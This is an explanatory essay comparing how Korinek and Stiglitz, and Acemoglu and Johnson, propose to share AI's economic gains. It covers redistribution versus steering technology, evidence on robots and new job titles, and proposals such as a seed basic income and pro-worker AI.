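# Redistribution or Steering: How Korinek, Stiglitz, Acemoglu and Johnson Differ on AI and Shared Prosperity

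## What the economists are arguing about and what they agree on

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise a country's total income while lowering what many of its people earn from work. Economists who take this possibility seriously have proposed two remedies. Redistribution lets the market set earnings, then taxes some people's income or wealth and pays the money to others. Steering acts earlier, using taxes, subsidies, research funding, a say for workers or persuasion to change which technologies firms develop and adopt, so that wages hold up and fewer people need compensation.

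Commentators usually associate Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with redistribution, and Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson with steering, though each pair endorses some of both. The two pairs disagree about whether human work will keep its economic value, and whether people who live on transfers could keep the political power to defend those transfers.

### The four economists and their work

Stiglitz, a longtime professor at Columbia University, was chief economist of the World Bank and shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics. Korinek is at the University of Virginia. According to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he studied financial crises until 2015, when the pace of AI progress and the experience of becoming a father led him to change subject. Acemoglu and Johnson both teach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Johnson was once chief economist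 of the International Monetary Fund. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize with James Robinson for research on how institutions make countries rich or poor.

Korinek now writes about AI's effects from inside an AI company. In March, Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reported that he was joining the economics team of the Anthropic Institute, on leave from the University of Virginia. The institute is the arm of Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, that studies how advanced AI affects society. Anthropic describes his job as leading an effort on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity, and Cole found him still heading that research in September. UVA Darden (2025) reported that he sat on an Anthropic advisory council in 2025 without pay, to keep his independence as a researcher. Tiku's *Why tech companies are poaching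 top economists* (2026) reports that some industry observers worry that corporate backing distorts the work of economists who make such moves. The worry is fair, but it applies mainly to Korinek's recent papers, because he set out his basic position in 2017 and 2019, before Anthropic existed.

The exchange of papers began in March 2017, when Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo circulated a study of industrial robots that was published in final form three years later. That December, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, asked who gains and who loses when machines replace workers. Korinek (2019) turned the argument into a short policy brief, *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, and he and Stiglitz later built a model of steering. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson drew on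 a thousand years of history to argue that new technology enriches ordinary people only when they have the power to claim a share. With their MIT colleague David Autor, they have since made the case for "pro-worker AI", their term for AI that makes human skill more valuable by expanding what workers can do. *New Frontiers*, by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), provides a long history of new kinds of jobs.

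Acemoglu's *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026) makes automation central to its account of liberalism's decline. Korinek co-edited a research volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), with fellow AI economists Agrawal and Brynjolfsson. He also led the Anthropic team that modeled the US economy to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

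### One innovation, two effects

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that any innovation has two effects. It increases total output, because technological progress by definition means producing more from the same inputs. It also changes prices and wages, and each change gives one side of a transaction exactly what the other loses. Korinek calls this zero-sum part "technological redistribution" because it happens through markets, without any government deciding on it.

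Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. A new automation technology raises output to 110, and once wages have adjusted, workers earn 54 and owners earn 56. Of the 16 that owners gain, 10 is new output and 6 previously went to workers.

Under redistribution, the government accepts this technology and taxes owners to pay workers at least the 6 they lost. Some of the money is lost to weaker incentives and administrative costs, but owners can give up 16 before they are worse off than at the start. Steering means choosing a different technology, which might raise output only to 107 but leave workers with 63 and owners with 44. Output is 3 lower than with the first technology, but no transfer is needed. A government could also get workers to 63 by taxing the owners of the first technology, and owners would still have more than under steering as long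 as less than a quarter of the money is lost. Above a quarter, steering is the cheaper way to get workers to 63. Much of the disagreement about remedies is therefore about how much money is lost in transfers and how much output is given up by steering.

Korinek and Stiglitz derive the shift from a model in which a machine can do anything a worker can. Each extra machine increases the supply of labor relative to buildings and other traditional capital, so wages fall and the return on that capital rises. In the long run, firms can build as many machine workers as they like, and the gains go to factors in fixed supply. Taxing those factors would not reduce their supply, and the proceeds could compensate everyone who lost.

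Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that compensating the losers from innovation is a substitute for missing insurance rather than charity. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, they would insure against inventions that destroy the value of their labor, and the winners would pay the losers under contract. Nobody can buy such a policy, partly because nobody can write a contract about a machine that does not yet exist. The argument leaves open whether a government can deliver the payments. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that where redistribution costs too much, the losers will rationally oppose progress.

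Radiology shows why it is hard to compensate for AI's effects on income. An AI system that reads scans may improve diagnosis and expand the use of imaging, and so increase output. It may also cut radiologists' pay and raise the pay of nurses and of specialists who no longer need to buy a radiologist's time. Korinek observes that a government would have to tax the nurses and pay the radiologists to undo this shift exactly. No tax office has the information to do that, and many people would think it unfair. He therefore proposes progressive taxes and a safety net instead. Where such transfers are not enough, he argues that policy should also discourage innovations that shift income in harmful ways, much as it discourages pollution.

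### Work as a bundle of tasks

Both pairs break jobs into tasks to predict which way an innovation shifts income. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* uses the example of a nurse's job, which contains tasks that AI doesn't affect, some it helps with, some it takes over and some that did not exist before it. In this framework, automation means moving a task from workers to machines or software.

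A firm gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply. If a lawyer costs $120 an hour and reviews four contracts in that time, each review costs $30, and software that does the same review for $20 takes the task. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, separate what happens next into three forces:

- A displacement effect: workers lose the automated task, which always lowers labor's share of income in the industry concerned.
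- A productivity effect: production becomes cheaper, people buy more, and firms need more workers for the tasks that machines still cannot do.
- A composition effect: automating industries grow at the expense of others, which changes how much labor the economy as a whole requires.

New tasks counteract displacement by creating new uses for human skill. Wages rise or fall depending on which effect is larger, and the theory doesn't determine which that will be.

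In recent work, Korinek and colleagues build on Acemoglu and Restrepo's models and thank Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo for comments. They define each of their scenarios partly by the share of AI use that automates rather than assists, and by the number of new human tasks that appear for each one automated. Acemoglu wants policy to change both quantities. The pairs can disagree about the future values of these quantities, and about how far anyone can influence them, without disagreeing about how the economy works.

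### Evidence from robots and new job titles

Industrial robots offer a fairly clean test of displacement, because they replace people at specific tasks such as welding, painting and packaging. Between 1993 and 2007 US industry added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones (722 of them, according to MIT Sloan), which are clusters of counties where people both live and work. They measured each zone's exposure to robots by combining its mix of employment before the robots came with the spread of robots across 19 industries, so a town full of car plants scores higher than one full of offices. An American industry's other troubles could be mistaken for the effect of robots, so they used adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States to isolate the part of US adoption that came from better technology.

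The share of the population in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77 percent in the average zone, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs, including jobs in shops and services that lost customers. The most exposed zones had shown no unusual trend between 1970 and 1990. The result holds when the car industry is excluded, and other kinds of machinery and computing had no such effect.

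National effects are harder to know because comparisons between towns miss the benefit that cheaper goods from a robot-heavy town bring to buyers elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for this with a model of trade between zones, which lowers the estimated losses to 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 percent of wages per additional robot per thousand workers, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. Their first version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points and 0.25 to 0.5 percent. These national estimates depend on the model's assumptions, while the local losses are well documented. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, using the same robot data across countries, estimated that robots raised wages overall, though they also found less employment for low-skill workers.

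The evidence on new tasks comes from job titles. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of some 30,000 titles that people write on their forms and updates it every decade. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions from 1940 to 2018 and recorded when each title first appeared, such as fingernail technician in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electrician in 2018. About six in ten US workers in 2018 held specialties that were absent in 1940. This figure can overstate how many workers do entirely new activities, because many new titles describe new expertise within an old activity, or a niche such as nail care that grew large enough to get its own entry.

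The source of the new job titles bears more directly on the steering argument. Autor and colleagues matched the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 to occupations. They counted a patent as augmenting if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automating if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. New titles followed augmenting patents but not automating ones. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmenting patents and shrank in those exposed to automating ones. To check that innovation was driving jobs and not the reverse, they traced the patents back to breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the pattern held.

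The study supports the premise of steering, that the kind of technology matters, but it did not test whether a government can choose the kind. Before 1980, new work was largely in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, it has been mainly in well-paid professional jobs and, secondarily, in low-paid services. Losses from automation appear to have grown over the past four decades while gains from augmentation have not, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too coarse to settle this.

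### How far has the labor share fallen?

If automation had outpaced new tasks for decades, the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, should have fallen. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that it has fallen much. In July 2026, he told Acemoglu in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* that the US labor share, adjusted for pay in company shares, has gone only from 62 to 60 percent, and that American wages are very high. He also cited a new study of France in which automation did not reduce the labor share, and argued that machines had created the link between mass production and shared prosperity.

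Acemoglu did not dispute the figures of 62 and 60. He replied that the evidence is very clear that automation lowers the labor share within firms and sectors, while national totals also reflect other changes, such as the growth of large retailers. He agreed that a lower share need not mean a lower wage. But he credited the fast wage growth of the 1940s to the 1970s less to automation than to the new tasks that came with it, and he fears that the AI industry will pursue automation and neglect new tasks. He noted that Japanese and South Korean carmakers redesigned jobs around their robots in ways American firms did not. Cowen pressed him to name a country where automation had lowered real wages overall since the Second World War. Acemoglu named none and pointed to the blue-collar workers in the robot study.

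Cowen has the stronger case on the size of the national decline, if one accepts his adjustment. If labor's share had stayed at 62 percent, workers' total pay would be only about 3 percent higher. Korinek, without that adjustment, found that the share had fallen from 66 to 58 percent since the Second World War. Without that fall, pay would be about 14 percent higher. He also excluded the extra earnings of college graduates, treating them as a return on education, and found that the share left for raw labor fell from 57 percent in 1967 to under 40 percent in 2017. Stock granted to employees tends to go to the well paid, so a labor share that includes it can hold steady while ordinary workers' portion falls.

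The labor share is a poor guide to living standards. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points to the most extreme scenario from Korinek's Anthropic team, in which the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent while output ends up 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Total labor income barely changes, because 0.45 times 1.32 is about 0.60. Acemoglu's case is stronger on the growth of ordinary pay. Since 1980 US output per person has roughly doubled while the median real wage has risen by barely 10 percent, according to *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a research foundation. Technology is only one possible cause of that gap, and Korinek's brief also lists trade, weaker unions and tax policy.

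### Each pair wants some of both

The INET article summarizes research by Korinek and Stiglitz on steering AI. They would push AI toward helping workers now, partly to allow time to build institutions that can share income if human labor later loses its value. Korinek had already called compensation and steering complementary in 2019. His present colleagues are asking whether a company can do the steering itself. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the scenarios paper, said in September 2026 that his team wanted to test the idea on Anthropic's own technology. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he added (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026).

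Acemoglu and Johnson reject a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every adult, but they support transfers through a stronger safety net for people who need it. Acemoglu also supports higher taxes on capital and lower taxes on labor because, he argues, the US tax code gives firms a financial incentive to replace people with machines. Higher capital taxes take money from owners, as redistribution does, and also make further automation a little less profitable.

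## Korinek and Stiglitz: steer while wages matter, then redistribute

Korinek and Stiglitz started with redistribution. In 2017 they set out the conditions under which a new technology can leave every group in society better off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. They later modeled steering as a remedy for countries whose transfers work badly, and their latest results suggest that steering is useful only up to a point.

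### When progress can benefit everyone

The cost of moving money from winners to losers matters most. If it is low enough, everyone can gain from an innovation that raises output, but if it is too high, no policy can make workers as well off as they were before. In that case, Korinek and Stiglitz hesitate to call the change an innovation, since it makes some people richer only by making others poorer.

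Korinek and Stiglitz offer the Great Depression as a possible example of how badly functioning markets can do harm even when transfers are free. Better farming methods cut crop prices and farm incomes. Farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what city workers made, so both groups lost. In their account, government spending in the Second World War ended the slump partly by moving farm workers to the cities and retraining them.

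Korinek and Stiglitz think it likely that everyone can gain from AI, though they cannot rule out the bleaker cases. Their main reason is that some of the gains can be taxed with little economic harm. If AI raises the income from a warehouse that already exists, taxing away the increase will not make the warehouse disappear, and its owner is no worse off than before. The same is true of land, which is in fixed supply. They also doubt that high taxes would deter the most successful innovators. They see little reason to think Bill Gates would have innovated or invested much less if the government had told him in advance that it would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

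Unlike the tax on land, the tax on the warehouse works only if the government can tell existing capital from new capital, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge. The government must also take investors by surprise, because anyone who expects a tax on AI windfalls will count it as a cost of building.

If outright transfers are impossible, a government can change the rules that determine who earns what. Shorter patents, for example, let competitors copy an invention sooner, which lowers prices for workers but also weakens the incentive to invent. The government can instead grant patents and use a tax on capital to compensate workers, as long as the tax does not reduce the supply of capital too much.

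*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a division among workers. People whose skills complement AI earn more, people it can replace earn less, and a transfer between them could leave both groups better off. But the calculation assumes that taxes on wages don't change how much people work, so it leaves out the loss from discouraging work, which is central to the dispute about redistribution.

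### Steering when transfers are not available

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) worked out what a government should do if it cannot redistribute income freely. The paper was a draft, and its section on economies that produce several goods was unfinished, but the basic model was in place.

The model compares the choices of an imaginary planner who wants to maximize people's welfare. If she can make free transfers, she picks the technology that yields the most output and then shares out the proceeds. Competitive firms pick the same technology, but they leave each person with whatever his or her labor and capital earn. If the planner cannot make transfers at all, she can help workers only by choosing a technology that pays them more. She keeps adjusting the technology until this sum, taken over everyone in the economy, is zero:

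(weight she puts on the person) × (value of an extra dollar to that person) × (change in that person's earnings)

A small change from the technology with the highest output barely reduces output, yet it can move a noticeable amount of income toward people who need it. So this planner will nearly always give up some output. She can get firms to make the same choice by subsidizing technologies that raise the value of what poorer people own, which is mainly their labor, and taxing technologies that lower it.

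Real governments fall between the two extremes, because they can make transfers but lose money in the process. In the draft, Korinek and Stiglitz left the best mix of steering and transfers to future research.

### A worked example

Their model of automation makes the trade-off concrete. Producing anything requires a range of tasks, and either capital (K) or labor (L) performs each one. If A is the share of tasks that capital performs, then:

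output = (K/A)^A × (L/(1−A))^(1−A)

Owners of capital earn the share A of output and workers earn the rest. Less automation therefore raises workers' share but reduces total output.

Korinek and Stiglitz prove only the general result that a planner automates less the more weight she puts on workers, so the numbers in this example are not theirs. Suppose that capital K is 0.4 and labor L is 0.6. The market automates 40 percent of tasks, which spreads capital and labor evenly, and output is exactly 1. If the planner holds automation to 30 percent, the same capital is used on fewer tasks and the same labor is spread over more, so output falls to 0.979. Workers still gain, because their income rises from 0.6 to 0.685, which is 70 percent of the lower output.

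Steering has cost owners 0.106 and given workers 0.085. The government could instead leave automation at 40 percent, tax owners 0.106 and pay the money to workers. Workers do better from the transfer than from steering if leakage, the share of each tax dollar lost on the way, is below about 20 percent.

Now suppose labor has lost most of its economic importance, so that K is 0.9 and L is 0.1. Cutting automation from 90 to 80.5 percent gives workers a similar gain.

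| | K = 0.4, L = 0.6 | K = 0.9, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share: market, then steered | 0.4, then 0.3 | 0.9, then 0.805 |
| Output | 1, then 0.979 | 1, then 0.960 |
| Workers' income | 0.6, then 0.685 | 0.1, then 0.187 |
| Owners' income | 0.4, then 0.294 | 0.9, then 0.773 |
| Leakage below which a transfer does better | about 20 percent | about 31 percent |

A government that loses 25 cents of every dollar it transfers should choose steering in the first economy and the transfer in the second.

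A government can combine steering with redistribution. In the first economy, lowering automation from 40 to 39 percent reduces output by just 0.0002 and gives workers almost 0.01, so that step is worthwhile even if transfers would lose only 3 percent to leakage. Each further step reduces output by more, so a government with a leaky tax system would do best to steer a little and use transfers for the rest.

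### Which technologies raise wages?

Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers gain more from technology that makes capital more productive than from technology that makes workers more productive, provided capital and labor are complements, meaning that firms need both and cannot easily replace one with the other. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, better ovens make cooks the bottleneck, so restaurants compete to hire them, whereas faster cooks make ovens the bottleneck, so much of the gain goes to whoever owns the ovens. A planner who can improve either capital or labor, and who cares mainly about workers, should therefore lean toward improving capital. Most research on the subject assumes that capital and labor are complements. Where firms can easily swap one for the other, as with a machine that does a person's whole job, the planner should lean toward improving labor instead.

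Ride-hailing apps show how becoming more productive can hurt workers. The apps cut the time drivers spend looking for passengers, so each driver can complete more trips in a day. The supply of driving seems to have grown faster than demand, and drivers' earnings suffered. By the same logic, the draft's leading example of labor-friendly AI, an intelligent assistant that guides people through their work, may or may not help them. An assistant that lets call-center staff handle twice as many calls will raise their pay only if demand for those calls grows enough.

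In some cases, steering could raise output as well as wages. A worker who is the only person able to do a job can bargain for high pay, so firms have a reason to simplify jobs until anyone can do them, even if this makes production less efficient. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the conveyor belt and the standardized procedures of fast-food restaurants are examples. A planner who gave enough weight to workers would choose more specialized jobs, and the economy would produce more.

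Steering this way requires someone to know in advance how an invention will affect wages. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that this is harder for more fundamental innovations. They suggest that inventors may be able to judge the effects when officials cannot, and that governments could commit to taxing or subsidizing an innovation once its effects are clear.

### When steering stops paying

Korinek and Stiglitz have since extended their analysis to an economy in which labor is losing its value. They reported the main result in a new version of *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz 2025) and restated it in the March 2026 version (Korinek and Stiglitz 2026). A country gains more from steering when its safety net is less efficient. As technology devalues labor, the gain from steering first rises, but beyond a critical threshold it declines and the best policy shifts toward more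 redistribution. Meanwhile, steering should aim less at labor productivity and more at human well-being.

The worked example suggests why the gain might rise before it falls. Steering gave workers a similar sum in both economies, but it added only 14 percent to their income in the first and nearly doubled it in the second, so the money mattered more to workers in the second. Steering also reduced output by about twice as much there. While labor still produces a good deal, workers' growing need can outweigh the growing loss of output. When labor produces almost nothing, supporting wages through the choice of technology sacrifices a great deal of output.

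There is a separate argument for making a robot tax, the best-known steering proposal, temporary. Someone who has done routine work for twenty years cannot easily change occupation, so taxing the robots that compete with her protects her income. Young people can still choose what to train for, and a tax that keeps routine pay high will draw some of them into work machines do better. After her generation retires, the tax mostly just reduces output. This argument depends on young people having better work to move into. If AI takes that work too, the case for ending the tax on schedule weakens, and the threshold Korinek and Stiglitz describe becomes the more important limit.

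### Phasing out work

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and his University of Virginia colleague Megan Juelfs look further ahead. They call labor economically redundant once machines can do any job for less than it costs to keep a person alive. Suppose the cost of machines halves every two years. Even if replacing a person in the hardest job now costs $1 billion and subsistence costs $1,000, machines would become cheaper in about 40 years.

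Korinek and Juelfs ask who should keep working as machines produce more of society's income. They again imagine a planner, this time one who values everyone equally and can distribute income freely. She gives everyone the same amount to consume, whatever they produce. An hour of free time is worth the same to each person, but some people produce less in an hour of work, so the least productive should stop first. The most productive keep working until machines produce enough for everyone to stop. Many welfare systems do the reverse, pushing people with low productivity into jobs.

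No government could adopt this plan as it stands, because the most productive people would work the longest for no extra pay. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that it ignores incentives and offer it as a benchmark. Its more practical implication is that payments should not depend on work. People who receive unconditional payments can turn down bad jobs, so employers have to offer better pay or conditions to fill them.

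Some people enjoy work so much that they should keep doing it almost regardless of the value of what they produce. Korinek and Juelfs suspect these people are a minority, citing a Gallup report that nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide do not feel engaged in their jobs. They also observe that losing a job tends to make people miserable, while retirement tends to make them happier. They attribute part of the difference to the customs around retirement and the shared belief that retired people have earned their rest, and they think society could build something similar for everyone.

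### A basic income that starts small

If labor became redundant, few families could live on their savings for long, because the wealth of the median American family equals about two years of income. Most people would then need support, so checking who qualifies would save little money. Korinek and Juelfs argue that a universal basic income would become the better system under those conditions. They do not want a large one yet, because existing programs direct money to poor people more efficiently and, as they calculated in 2022, paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all federal revenue.

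Korinek (2023) proposed a "seed UBI" in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, a written statement to the US Senate. The payment would be nominal at first, so the government could prepare without paying the full cost now. It would build the system for paying everyone and set a rule that raises the payment automatically if AI displaces workers. It could also use the system to send out money in a recession or after a natural disaster.

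In his article for INET, Korinek calls the scheme a Seed Universal Income and ties it to the growth of non-labor income. Suppose national income is 100 and owners of capital receive 40. If national income rises to 150 and the owners' share rises to 60 percent, they receive 90, and the seed income more than doubles without a new law.

Public ownership could serve the same purpose. Korinek and Juelfs discuss a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that large companies hand over shares to a public fund, which would pay every citizen a yearly dividend. Citizens would share in the risks of AI as well as its profits. Korinek's INET article also lists public stakes in AI companies among the alternatives to a Seed Universal Income.

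A national scheme of either sort does not help people in countries that lose work to AI but have no AI companies to tax. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that giving $100 a year to everyone on Earth would cost $790 billion, roughly what the world's ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. They look to charity and development aid from the companies and countries that gain the most, because no international body can raise that much money.

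### What to tax when wages shrink

A government that supports more people while wages shrink will need revenue from sources other than wages. Korinek and Juelfs recommend taxing land, as well as pollution and congestion, which a tax would usefully discourage. They would also tax whoever gains unexpectedly when labor loses its value. That tax is hard to combine with the Seed Universal Income, because a government that announces years ahead that payments will rise with owners' income also warns investors that their taxes may rise. Their gains will then no longer be unexpected.

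Workers might prefer to tax capital more broadly. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer study policy chosen by majority vote, with a partial basic income as one of the options. They find that in the long run it is then optimal to pay for the basic income by taxing capital at a higher rate than labor. Most countries have instead reduced the tax burden on capital income in recent decades.

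### Stiglitz and basic income

Stiglitz has not co-authored any of Korinek's proposals for a basic income, though he and Acemoglu both commented on the paper by Korinek and Juelfs. In 2017, Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that subsidizing jobs is better than paying everyone a basic income if people find meaning in their jobs. They left open whether people need jobs to find meaning, since most retired people live meaningful lives. Several of the other measures they listed also work through employment, including wage subsidies, a higher minimum wage where employers have too much bargaining power, and better pay in public services.

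Five years later, Korinek and Juelfs concluded instead that meaning alone does not justify a subsidy, because people who find their work meaningful can keep doing it while receiving a basic income. In their view, the government should encourage work only if one person's job benefits others, for instance by holding a community together, or if people underestimate how much good their own jobs do them. Both may be true, and Korinek and Juelfs accept that a government might support jobs during the transition, but they expect society to find better ways to provide these benefits in the long run.

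Basic income came up again in the 2021 draft, though only as a thought experiment. Korinek and Stiglitz showed that the larger the payment everyone receives, the more steering should aim to make jobs satisfying and the less it should aim to raise pay. They wanted well-paid jobs for everyone partly because they thought large transfers to people who can no longer earn a living might be politically difficult to sustain.

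## Acemoglu and Johnson: redirect technology, build worker power, reject a basic income

Korinek and Stiglitz treat politics mostly as a limit on how much redistribution a country can manage, while Acemoglu and Johnson start with politics. In *Power and Progress* they argue that a new technology enriches ordinary people only if it makes employers want more workers and those workers are strong enough to claim part of the gain. Unions, voters and civil society can supply that strength, which economists call countervailing power.

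Neither condition is enough alone. Windmills, horseshoes and new crops raised output in medieval Europe, but peasants could not keep the surplus. The nobility took it and built cathedrals, according to a summary of the book by the MIT Stone Center, where Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson all work. A strong union also has little to bargain with once the employer no longer needs its members.

### Weavers and carmakers

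The book's main warning comes from the early British cotton industry. Mill owners mechanized spinning first, which made yarn cheap and created plenty of work for hand weavers. Then factories adopted the power loom. Weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, according to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. The mills mainly hired children and unmarried women, because the work now required nimble fingers and no long training. The influential economist David Ricardo had expected machines to help workers, but he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers (MIT Stone Center, 2026).

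In a 2023 Equitable Growth interview, *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, Acemoglu said that British workers as a whole gained little real income in the first 80 or 90 years of industrialization. Their hours grew longer and their housing got worse. Pay eventually rose, partly because railways, new industries and offices needed people with new skills, and partly because workers gained the vote, unions and legal protection. He objects to calling those early decades a transition because nothing guaranteed that conditions would improve.

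The postwar United States is the hopeful case. For about three decades, output per person in more than a dozen industrial countries grew by over 2 percent a year, and inequality fell in most of them. American factories automated quickly, but they also created new skilled jobs, and firms had to train people and pay well to fill them. Unions bargained over the terms of automation. The United Auto Workers sometimes got General Motors to pair it with training and new job titles. West Coast dockworkers accepted shipping containers in return for a reorganization of their work, and ended up with more jobs and higher pay. In Acemoglu's account, technology shifted toward automation after 1980, just as unions weakened. Labor's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016.

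The economics writer Noah Smith disputes the British case in *Book review*, on his blog Noahpinion. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that real wages rose by about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820, and output per worker by about 16 percent. On these figures, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Profits rose from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but landowners' share shrank and labor's share hardly changed. Smith adds that wages rose sharply in China, and incomes tripled in Bangladesh, while factories in both countries adopted later versions of the same textile machines.

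The best reply to Crafts's figures is the narrower claim that machines ruined one trade. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, concentrate on cotton weavers, whose real wages did not rise for decades while cotton textiles became one of Britain's largest industries. Historians argue about average wages in the period, but hardly anyone doubts the collapse in weaving. Crafts's figures therefore weaken only the broader claim that machines enriched owners at the expense of workers in general. The narrower claim gives less support to steering, though. If weavers lost while labor as a whole kept its share, other workers must have gained, and compensating the weavers might have served them as well as developing a different kind of loom.

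### Five kinds of technology

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* applies the argument to AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson start from the premise that expertise is valuable when someone needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep travelers from colliding, but crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year because almost any adult can learn the job in days, while controllers earn about $145,000 because their training takes years.

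They then sort technologies by what each does to expertise. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Down | Down |
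| Expertise-leveling | A fingertip sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a lab | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for others | Up or down |
| Task-creating | Fiber-optic networks need specialist installers | Up | Up |

Better tools have an uncertain effect on workers' earnings because, as Korinek and Stiglitz argued about ride-hailing, extra output can push prices down. If a new tool lets every electrician do fifteen jobs a week instead of ten, but competition cuts the price of a job from $50 to $30, each earns $450 a week instead of $500.

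New tasks avoid this problem because no one is already doing them. They also help explain why two centuries of automation have not driven labor's share toward zero. North American workers receive about 60 percent of national income and North African workers about 43 percent, although North America has automated far more.

Three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics show how much depends on design. The United States has 161,000 of these mechanics, and their median pay is $79,000.

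- The Automator uses cameras and sensors to direct an untrained person through each repair. Airlines no longer need certified skill, so they stop paying for it.
- The Assistant suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, handles the paperwork and provides practice cases. Mechanics can take on harder repairs, but juniors can now compete for work that used to belong to seniors.
- Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the trainees take no one's job.

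Only Liftoff is pro-worker without qualification, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such tools may be rare. New tasks raise pay only when they demand scarce expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, but paid low wages because the skills were common or quick to learn.

In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone could tell from the paper what pro-worker AI is. The paper's real examples partly support him. Schneider Electric's assistant for engineers and electricians reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but nobody has data on its effect on wages. The example with the best evidence is a chatbot that makes phone calls for delivery workers in China with hearing impairments. It eliminated the gap between their customer reviews and those of other workers. But other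 couriers could already make those calls, so under the paper's own scheme the chatbot looks closer to expertise-leveling than to a source of new tasks.

### Why firms might choose the wrong tools

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why firms may not want pro-worker tools even when those tools raise productivity. The most interesting concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays a hard-to-replace worker $35 an hour, her next-best job pays $25, and a machine can do her work for $30. If the firm automates, it saves $5 and the worker loses $10. Total output falls because the economy spends $30 on a machine to free up labor worth $25. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms do aim automation at such well-paid tasks.

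Developers build what these firms will buy. Start-ups also design products that large technology companies might want, or that make the start-ups attractive to acquire. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the ideals of computer science, a field that treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as its highest goal. That goal gives researchers little reason to study how machines could assist people.

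They admit that their evidence is anecdotal and that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes to automation. They also disagree a little among themselves. In an April 2026 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), Acemoglu said that pro-worker AI would require a complete change in the industry's focus. He described Autor as more hopeful that good uses will emerge anyway, though Autor wasn't sure he agreed with that description.

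Their case that AI suits collaboration depends on AI being unreliable. A tool that makes mistakes can still be useful for advising an expert, but it would have to be right almost every time to replace one. The argument weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes.

### Nine policies and a tax gap

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that governments should:

- use public spending on health care and education to encourage AI that supports staff
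- hire AI experts of their own
- fund research on how AI and people can work well together
- run competitions for developers, with prizes
- tax firms equally for hiring workers and for buying equipment or software
- enforce antitrust law against dominant AI companies
- give workers a say in how employers use AI
- protect people whose work or know-how AI companies use as training data
- loosen licensing rules that stop nurses, paralegals and others from doing more with better tools

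Public spending is probably the government's strongest tool for redirecting technology. Government insurance programs pay for 43 percent of the country's $4.9 trillion in health care spending, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. In 2009, for example, Congress passed a law that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and penalized those that didn't. The share of hospitals with electronic records then rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent within a decade.

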